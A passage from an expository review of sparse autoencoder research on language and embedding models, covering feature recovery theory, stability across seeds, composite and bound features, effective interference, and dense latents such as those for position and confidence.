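where C is a constant. This holds if the SAE uses the right number of active latents and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more and more features, starting with the commonest.

Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for very few words. The person might invent the word "sidewalktree" to describe the usual view in one word instead of two. But describing a tree in a field would then take "sidewalktree" and a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary and the description would each need two words, so "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better.

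The example works only if the person sometimes sees a tree without a sidewalk. The theorem therefore assumes that, for any two features, each is absent in at least a fixed fraction of the cases where the other is present. Labradors and dogs violate this assumption because every Labrador is a dog, so Peng and colleagues proved a separate version for parent and child features. This version assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary separately, so one merged direction cannot reconstruct both exactly. A large enough SAE then has latents that match the activation patterns of the parent and of each child. Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary contains no such pairs is consistent with this result because it concerns an L1 penalty, which merging reduces even when there are latents to spare.

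The guarantee also covers only a modest number of features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number covered is proportional to the square root of the number of latents. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations, the SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the guarantee covers.

### Tests on two embedding models

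Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so that software can find similar texts. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts with each model and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

If SAEs recover the most common features first, the latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. At 32,768 latents, the shares fell to 48.5 and 38.9 per cent. The number of persistent directions still rose (from 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini), as expected if a larger SAE adds both stable features and a longer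 tail of unstable ones.

Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave match rates of 59.7 and 66.4 per cent at 4,096 latents. On synthetic data that obeyed the postulate, the same kind of test gave about 95 per cent, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Real embeddings therefore fit the theory less well than the synthetic data did.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both sets of texts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one with none. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions in one SAE had a match in the SAE for another mixture. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most, the median match rate was 1 per cent and the maximum was 15 per cent. So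 not every method finds the same directions in data this similar. But principal components are a weak comparison, since a small change in the data can rotate components that have similar variance.

The third test concerned nested concepts: word prefixes, cities with their countries and continents, and the biological classification of species. For each category, the researchers picked the single latent that best identified its members. At every level of the hierarchies, average recovery was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Recovery of some parent concepts fell in medium-sized SAEs and rose again in larger ones. The table shows, for each prefix, the share of words that activated the best latent for "starts with a".

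| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The return of the parent is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because the largest SAE also had more active latents per text, 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. However, loosening the limit also reduced the share of persistent directions in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent.

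### The same data with a different seed

Peng and colleagues propose testing their theory next on the inner layers of language models. Those layers have to compute the next word, whereas an embedding model has to place similar texts near one another. Other researchers have already measured how stable SAEs are on those layers by training several that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

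The best-known results come from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of latents were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

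Many of these orphans were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the orphan would be active. Its similarity to its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

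Two later studies looked at individual latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three on Pythia-70m for *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. All the results below use the 0.7 threshold, but only Paulo and Belrose also applied it to the encoder.

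| Study | Model | Latents | Share of latents that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in one other SAE |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% in one other SAE |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of the others |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64% in both others |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% in one other SAE |
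| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 55% in one other SAE |

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Peng and colleagues also found that larger SAEs learn less consistent features across seeds, and the recovery principle predicts stability only for the most common features. On this reading, SAEs trained with different seeds differ in the rare features they learn.

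That makes commonness the crucial test, and the evidence for it from language models is much weaker. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 per cent of comparisons. Lim and colleagues found that frequency separated stable from unstable latents in only 61 per cent of comparisons in Pythia-70m, and did no better than chance in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found many orphans that were active more often than the latents shared by all their SAEs. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that were almost never active, which removes some of the rare latents that the theory predicts will be unstable. Even so, the recovery principle does not yet explain which latents are stable inside a language model.

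More training makes SAE features more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2 per cent of latents had a strict match. After 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE's features have stabilised. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for as long as 10 billion tokens, and about 8 per cent of latents still almost never recurred in other runs.

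Gerasimov and colleagues found that the remaining, unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same low-dimensional region of activation space, although their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. They reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in almost every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Compressed sensing explains why. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different codes can give the same activation. Even if a model had a definite set of features in such a region, a sparsity penalty could not reliably find them.

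### Stable directions with unstable codes

Song and colleagues think researchers are too pessimistic about whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same features. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched directions in TopK SAEs trained on language models. The share of latents that match could still be much lower. If 60 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.55, the average would also be about 0.80.

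Two SAEs can also learn similar directions but activate different latents on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. On Pythia-160M, they found that matched directions in TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by 40 per cent. With 40 active latents per token in each SAE, that is about 23 shared out of 57 active in either one. Someone who reads the latents on a single sentence would therefore get a substantially different description from each SAE.

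Nelson and colleagues also proved that the directions and codes become nearly unique under certain conditions. Reconstruction error must be low, features must occur in varied combinations, and the directions active on any two inputs must together come close to the restricted isometry property. An SAE designed to meet these conditions, with a multi-step encoder, reached 99.7 per cent overlap on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M the same design reached only 37.5 per cent, although it reconstructed better than the ordinary TopK SAE. A simpler change, allowing negative latent values, raised the overlap there to 63 per cent. Nelson and colleagues attribute the multi-step design's poor result to training, but the result could equally mean that the activations do not have the assumed structure.

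### What a match can prove

A similarity of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of two dictionaries at random, no pair of latents reached 0.7. But it is a loose standard for saying that two latents represent the same feature. If the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular, the merged direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.707 to each, so an SAE with the merged latent would count as having recovered either one.

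A direction can also recur in another SAE without representing the same concept. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent for "starts with a" still pointed mostly along the corresponding direction in the largest SAE, but it missed most words beginning with ab-, ap- and as-. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are not typical between SAEs trained with different seeds, since the activations of their matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90.

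Even when SAEs trained from different seeds learn exactly the same feature, they may be making the same mistake. If merging two features lowers the loss, it does so whatever the seed. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of latents were stable with an L1 penalty, compared with 52 per cent for TopK at about the same sparsity, although L1 gives the stronger incentive to merge. Lim and colleagues found that the most stable latents tended to have directions close to those of their neighbours. Peng and colleagues interpret such clusters as mixtures of atomic features that a large enough SAE would separate. If they are right, some of the most stable latents are not atomic.

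Stability depends on something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. In the trained GPT-2, deleting stable latents from the reconstruction damaged next-word prediction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, so the stable latents carry information that GPT-2 uses. But a merged latent for dogs and labradors would also carry such information, because deleting it removes both directions at once. To find out whether the model uses them as one unit or two, researchers would have to change each direction separately and compare the effects on the model's behaviour.

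## Combinations, correlations and relations between concepts

A sparsity penalty can merge two concepts even when neither contains the other. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes by six perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input shows one coloured shape. An SAE with a latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents per input. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out that an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. The L1 total also falls, from 2 to 1.41, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 1.41. Cao and colleagues list this problem, feature composition, alongside splitting and absorption.

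If there are only seven latents, the extra one represents the most common combination. For example, if 40 per cent of inputs are red triangles, a "red triangle" latent lowers the average L0 from 2 to 1.6. The "red" latent then stays off for red triangles, much as a parent latent does under absorption.

Composite latents also hide a regularity. Changing a red square to a blue square shifts the activation by the same amount and in the same direction as changing a red triangle to a blue triangle. The six separate latents capture this, so they can represent a blue triangle even if none appeared in training. The other eight composites can't, because no combination of them with nonnegative coefficients gives blue plus triangle. The sparsity penalty depends only on how many latents are active and how strongly, so it doesn't reward this ability to generalize.

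Toy experiments with two pairs of alternatives, such as two colours and two shapes, show the same preference. When every input contained one member of each pair, SAEs mostly learned the four combinations. This is partly an unfair test, since such data give little reason to prefer the separate properties. But even when three quarters of the inputs contained only one property, SAEs only sometimes recovered the separate properties.

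### Stitching SAEs and taking latents apart

To look for composites in real SAEs, Leask and colleagues first moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. If a latent from a larger SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in a smaller one, adding it usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the nearest directions in the SAE with 768 had similarities to it of only about 0.3.

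Adding a latent above the threshold usually made reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice. The researchers therefore swapped such latents for their counterparts rather than adding them. Some latents had several counterparts. For example, a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To break up these apparent composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for Android into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent from five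 options 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be split into smaller ones. They conclude that no SAE size provides such a set, because small SAEs are incomplete and large ones contain units that can be split further. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

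The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is strong, but it is compatible with the fixed set of features that Peng and colleagues propose. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out the nine composites, because it allows other dictionaries with more directions. The evidence that the directions in large SAEs are not atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model could also have an indivisible Einstein direction that lies close to its "scientist" direction because the two concepts occur together. A meta-SAE would probably split that direction into the same parts.

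### The binding problem

A picture of a red square and a blue triangle has the same four features as a picture of a blue square and a red triangle: red, blue, square and triangle. If the activation is the sum of the four feature directions, it is the same for both pictures, so no SAE can tell them apart. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates this binding problem with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

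Composite latents look like a solution, since "red square" and "blue triangle" would identify the first picture. But if the direction for a red square is just red plus square, then

(red + square) + (blue + triangle) = (blue + square) + (red + triangle),

and the activations are still identical. A model that distinguishes the two pictures in a single activation must represent a red square as something other than this sum. In that case a "red square" latent could be one of the model's own units. The same latent could therefore be a mistake in one model and correct in another.

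In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed representing such pairs as fillers in roles. For example, a colour can fill the role of the square's colour. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of the number 3 in the role of numerator. Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a matrix for the pair, called their tensor product. The matrices for all pairs are then added up.

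Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the roles for square and triangle also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rows stand for colours and columns for shapes.

| Picture | Red row | Blue row | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue triangle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 0), red |
| Blue square, red triangle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (0, 1), blue |

Multiplying the matrix by the square's role vector gives the last column. This step, called unbinding, also works when the vectors are long and have no zeros, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the role vectors are not perpendicular, unbinding uses a slightly different vector in place of each role vector. A network would also have to compress the matrix, because two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a matrix of a million numbers.

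Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler scheme that multiplies the first item's vector by one fixed matrix and the second item's by another, then adds the results. Each concept then has two directions, which they call echo features, one for each position. If a model stored information about the current and the previous word this way, an SAE might find two latents for toxic language. Removing only one of them could leave much of the toxicity in place.

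### Whether bound codes stay sparse

Under both schemes, each concept in a given role has a fixed direction, so the activation is still a weighted sum, but the number of possible features changes. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts and each of two items has five of them.

| Scheme | Possible features | Active features | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | up to 10 | up to 1% |
| One matrix per position | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
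| Tensor product of the two items | 1,000,000 | 25 | 0.0025% |

The tensor product has the smallest share of its features active, but the largest number. A TopK SAE limited to ten active latents could not represent all 25. It would also need a huge dictionary and enough data to learn every pair. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which might be too rare to get its own latent even if "inspiring" and "architecture" each have one.

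Binding can also produce a code that is not sparse. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied the model trained on the game Othello. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in it, one for each pair of a square (64 in total) and a state (own disc, opponent's disc or empty). Every square is always in exactly one state, so 64 of the 192 pairs, or a third, are present on every input. A penalty that favours a handful of active latents is poorly suited to representing the whole board.

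The 192 directions are also related to one another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg rebuilt the board with 99 per cent accuracy from one vector per square, one vector per state and a shared rule for combining them. This took 58 per cent as many parameters as the separate directions. A generic compression of the same size reached only 85 per cent. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout, as about 60 per cent of each one's nearest neighbours represented adjacent squares. The researchers do not claim that the model computes tensor products, but they ask whether some SAE latents are really bindings of simpler components.

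Language models show similar structure on simple sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It fitted a tensor product code to the activations of three language models and three embedding models, then derived an SAE from that code with one latent for each word in each role. The SAE has 159 latents, and only three are active per sentence, so this code is sparse.

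The derived SAEs explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, slightly less than SAEs trained in the usual way, but their latents matched the word-role pairs at least as well. For the embedding model ModernBERT, the best latent for a pair was more active on a sentence with that pair than on one without it 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a trained TopK SAE. These results don't yet show that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object share a component, since 159 unrelated directions might match the pairs equally well. A small additional test gives better evidence of shared components, because the fitted code also worked for word-role pairs that Zhang and McCoy had left out of its training data.

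### How language models keep track of what belongs together

A language model has a separate activation for every token, which makes binding easier. In "a red square and a blue triangle", the activation at "square" can contain red and square without blue, so a plain sum is enough to bind them there. The model can later read the colour from that activation.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated how models track which person goes with which thing in a text. In one example, a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and must say what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale and Ann, who comes second, loves pie, and the model must say what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first. If the copied activation contains Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", which comes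 second in the first text. If it contains the name Ann, the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the answer, the model should say "pie".

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, each with three related items instead of two, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. A formula combining all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

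SAEs are poorly suited to these mechanisms. A signal for "the second pair" carries no information about Ann or pie, so a latent for it would be active on unrelated texts. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggests that some models mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them similar vectors in a special part of activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas note that these vectors could be practically random as long as different pairs get different ones. Dictionary learning extracts directions that recur across texts, so it might find nothing useful in them. The descriptive claim would then be incomplete, because part of the activation would carry information without being a sum of a few recurring features.

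### When overlap between concepts helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that when concepts often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, overlap between their directions can improve a network's accuracy. The standard account of superposition instead treats overlap as noise that has little effect because features rarely occur together.

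They trained small networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, then to recover the record. The network represents each word as a direction. Its estimate for a word adds the squared length of that word's direction if the word is present, the direction's overlaps with those of the other words present, and a constant offset. Negative totals become zero. For example, if the squared length for "Christmas" is 0.6, its overlaps with "December" and "carol" are both 0.4, and the offset is −0.4, then the estimate for "Christmas" is 1 when those three are the only listed words in the passage.

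| Words present | Estimate for "Christmas" |
|---|---|
| December | 0 |
| Christmas | 0.2 |
| Christmas, December, carol | 1 |
| December, carol | 0.4 |

The network recovers "Christmas" perfectly when it appears with the words that usually accompany it, and poorly when it appears alone. The last row shows the drawback, which is that the network partly detects "Christmas" when those words appear without it. Prieto and colleagues found this pattern for "Beatles". Their network could barely recover the word in isolation, but the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it.

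Overlap also lets the network use smaller weights. Keeping 10,000 words apart in the standard way requires directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the words' correlations allow the network to summarise them in 1,000 dimensions, the total can be about 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours overlap. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. Real language models also place related concepts close together, but the networks in these experiments are far simpler, so the results don't show that the cause is the same.

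### Effective interference

The angle between two directions is thus a poor guide to how much they interfere. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between latents i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρ is the dot product of the two decoder directions, π is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. Two latents with nearly identical directions have no effective interference if they are never active together. A pair with ρ = 0.5 scores 0.01 if both latents are active on one input in ten with M = 0.2, or on one input in a thousand with M = 20.

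Twice the sum of these terms over all pairs is the part of the reconstruction's average squared length that comes from overlap. Positive interference, which Costa and Tolooshams call constructive, makes the reconstruction longer than it would be with perpendicular directions, and negative interference makes it shorter.

The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M. During training, the directions came to overlap more overall, while effective interference fell from its peak. The SAEs seem to have reduced overlap mainly between latents that are active together. The size of this reduction depended on the encoder. When the encoder had to use the decoder's directions, with the same length and no offset, latents that were often strongly active together ended up nearly perpendicular. When it could have an offset, a different length or separate directions, some of these pairs kept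 a positive overlap.

An encoder whose directions differ from the decoder's can distinguish two features even when their decoder directions overlap. Suppose the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and both features have strength 1, so the activation is (1.6, 0.8). An encoder that reuses the decoder directions computes a score of 1.6 for each latent, which is too high. An encoder with weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) computes the correct score of 1 for both. In SAEs with separate encoders, the positive and negative terms together amounted to 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's squared length.

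These results weaken the case for forcing all dictionary directions to be perpendicular, since much of the overlap either has no effect or may reflect real relations between concepts. But effective interference describes SAE latents, which may not match the model's own features. The sign of effective interference also doesn't show whether an interaction is beneficial, as Costa and Tolooshams stress. Two nearly identical latents that are always active together would count as highly constructive, even if one is redundant.

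## Features that are active on a large share of inputs

Features with overlapping directions interfere little when they rarely occur together. A feature present in a third of all inputs occurs alongside nearly every other feature, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't suit it either, because a single λ for the whole dictionary treats all features as equally rare.

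SAEs learn some frequently active latents even though they are trained for sparsity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than a tenth of tokens. Many are active on 10 to 50 per cent. The paper's figures imply that roughly a hundred of the 16,384 latents in an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense. These make up under 1 per cent of the dictionary, but at least ten of them are active on an average token.

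### Removing the dense subspace

Dense latents may reflect something in the model, which would contradict the idea that every feature is rare, or they may only be a by-product of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues erased the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE formed very few dense latents, although it should have formed a fresh set if the training procedure produced them by itself. When the researchers instead erased the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, many dense latents appeared again. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

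Longer training did not remove dense latents either, as their number levelled off early. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that SAEs trained from different seeds find the same dense subspace, although the individual dense latents differ.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in Gemma's activations, but weaker evidence about what those directions contain. Those directions probably held much more of the variance than the control directions. A region where many sparse features overlap might also produce dense latents, and erasing that region would remove them too. Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

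### Why dense latents come in opposing pairs

Most dense latents are paired with another latent that points in nearly the opposite direction, and the two are never active together. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. A latent's score was its highest product. Exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30 per cent of tokens. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

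Dorrell showed that even a perfectly optimised dictionary would contain such pairs. He considered activations that vary along a single direction, so each input is one number x. The decoder has an offset b, and its latents cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs one latent that points up for x above b and another that points down for x below b.

If the L1 penalty is weak, the reconstruction is almost exact, and the latent values add up to the total distance |x − b| between the feature's values x and the offset b. Setting b to the median of x minimises this total. If the feature is absent from more than half of inputs, the median is zero, so no value lies below it and one latent is enough. If the feature is present in more than half, the median is above zero, and the code needs a second latent for the values below it. Here are two cases with five inputs each.

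| Feature values | Best offset | Upward latent | Downward latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 | Never active |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second case the latent values add up to 5, compared with 6 for a single latent and an offset of zero. Using more than two latents would not help, because Dorrell proved that two are always enough for a single direction, even if some inputs form a separate cluster of very high values.

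The second row shows that a pair of latents can be misleading when read separately. The downward latent is active on exactly the two inputs that lack the feature, so someone labelling it would look for a concept that those inputs share. The upward latent is inactive on an input where the feature is weakly present. Neither latent matches the feature on its own, but subtracting one from the other and adding the offset recovers it.

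The calculation may also explain why dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias vector, as the workshop abstract reports. Each dense feature adds its median to the offset, while rare features add nothing because their median is zero.

Dorrell's result implies that no latent should be active on more than half of inputs, and he notes that this matches the 10 to 50 per cent that Sun and colleagues describe. But many SAEs exceed this limit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured how often the most frequently active latent was active in each of a large collection of SAEs. The median was at least 99 per cent of inputs for ReLU, JumpReLU and two other designs, and about 60 per cent for TopK. In one JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, a tenth of all latents were active on more than 90 per cent of inputs.

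The penalty explains part of the discrepancy. L0 adds the same penalty for every active latent, however strongly it activates. So if the reconstruction has to be almost exact and the variable rarely takes the same value twice, the penalty for one latent that is always active is no higher than for a pair. This does not explain the ReLU SAEs, which normally use L1. They may be far from the optimum, or the limit may not hold when there are thousands of directions instead of one.

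If latents can be negative, a single latent can represent both sides of the offset. In the second row of the table, its values would be −1, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with the same L1 total of 5. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues' pairs disappeared under AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the values largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. This saves dictionary space but doesn't reduce the number of latents active at once, since only one latent of a pair was ever active at a time. Nelson and colleagues describe the change as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters. The variable still isn't sparse, because the signed latent is active on four of the five inputs, while each latent of the pair was active on two.

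### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent in Gemma 2 2B. The simplest kind tracks position. The researchers measured the model's activation along each dense latent's direction at every token of 5,000 texts, and correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They required a rank correlation of only 0.4, positive or negative, which can leave 84 per cent of the variation in ranks unexplained. More convincingly, the pattern of one paragraph latent did not change when they inserted extra line breaks, so it seems to follow real paragraphs. A feature like this could hardly be sparse, because every token has a position, and predicting where a sentence ends, for example, requires this information.

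Other dense latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". A token's group predicted whether these latents were active, with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Position and word type are both easy to understand, so a dense feature can be interpretable.

A third kind seems to have no fixed meaning. These latents stay active over long stretches of text, and the active latent in a pair often switches when the topic changes. In layer 12, one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call these latents context-binding because they may work like the mechanisms that keep track of which things belong together in a text.

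To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text, with and without a push towards one latent of a pair. Another language model judged which latent's passages from the same text the continuation resembled. For some pairs, more than three quarters of the changes in verdict were towards the latent being pushed. When the judge compared continuations with passages from other texts, it called 53 to 80 per cent of cases unclear, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when the passages came from the same text. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because a continuation about a casino will naturally resemble other passages about that casino more than passages about anything else. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could instead represent some general property that is hard to describe.

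The evidence is more direct for latents that regulate the model's confidence. The last step of a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix to score every possible next token, and some directions in the activation hardly affect any score. Just before this step, the model rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3. If the model adds a perpendicular part of length 4 that hardly affects them, the total length is 5, and rescaling to length 1 leaves the first part at 0.6 instead of 1. The scores move closer together, so the prediction is less certain.

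Only about 0.4 per cent of latents in the last layer's SAE had encoder directions substantially in this harmless region. But three quarters of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 per cent of all the SAE's dense latents. Erasing the directions of one pair lowered the uncertainty of Gemma's predictions. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the pair affects uncertainty through the rescaling. Erasing other latents in the same region had almost no effect, so their function is unknown.

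The last layer also has dense latents that raise or lower the scores of tokens starting with a particular letter. One was active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with T. There were 21 such dense latents, about a fifth of the layer's total. Narrower latents for prefixes such as "br" were active on less than 1 per cent of tokens, which looks like ordinary feature splitting.

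The sixth kind is a pair of features that mostly reconstructs the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. This describes the pair's geometry but not what the features represent.

The types of dense latents change with depth. Latents for word types appear mainly in the first few layers. Latents for position in sentences and paragraphs appear before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text appear throughout. Context-binding latents are typical of the middle layers. The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two, where the letter latents become dense. The dense subspace stays similar across layers 0 to 4 and again across layers 10 to 22, then shifts near the end.

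The six kinds together cover less than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may represent real features, but along the wrong axes. If two dense variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the average L1 penalty is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes in their plane, so it cannot identify the true pair. This would also explain why the dense subspace recurs across seeds while the individual latents do not.

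### A small dense part beside a sparse one

Dense features refute the claim that every feature is rare, but they are compatible with the claim that each input has few active features. They also seem to be a small minority. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the typical share of latents active on more than 90 per cent of inputs was 0.02 to 0.04 per cent, or three to seven latents out of 16,384. One could therefore keep the sparse dictionary and add a small dense part that has no penalty:

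x̂ = Dz + UVx + b.

Here V maps the activation to a few dozen numbers, and U maps them back. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend reserving some capacity for dense subspaces, and they object to penalties designed to remove dense latents.

The dense part would recover a subspace but not the individual features in it, since any rotation of its axes reconstructs equally well. It might also recover the wrong subspace, because training for reconstruction favours the directions with the most variance, and Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents lie largely outside the top five principal components.

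The errors SAEs leave are another way to judge the proposal. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of SAEs on GPT-4 and needed a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. Under this formula, about 20 per cent of the variance would remain unexplained with 32 active latents per token, and 18 per cent with 128, however large the dictionary. The researchers suggested that activations might contain other components, such as unstructured noise. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since an infinitely wide SAE would leave no error.

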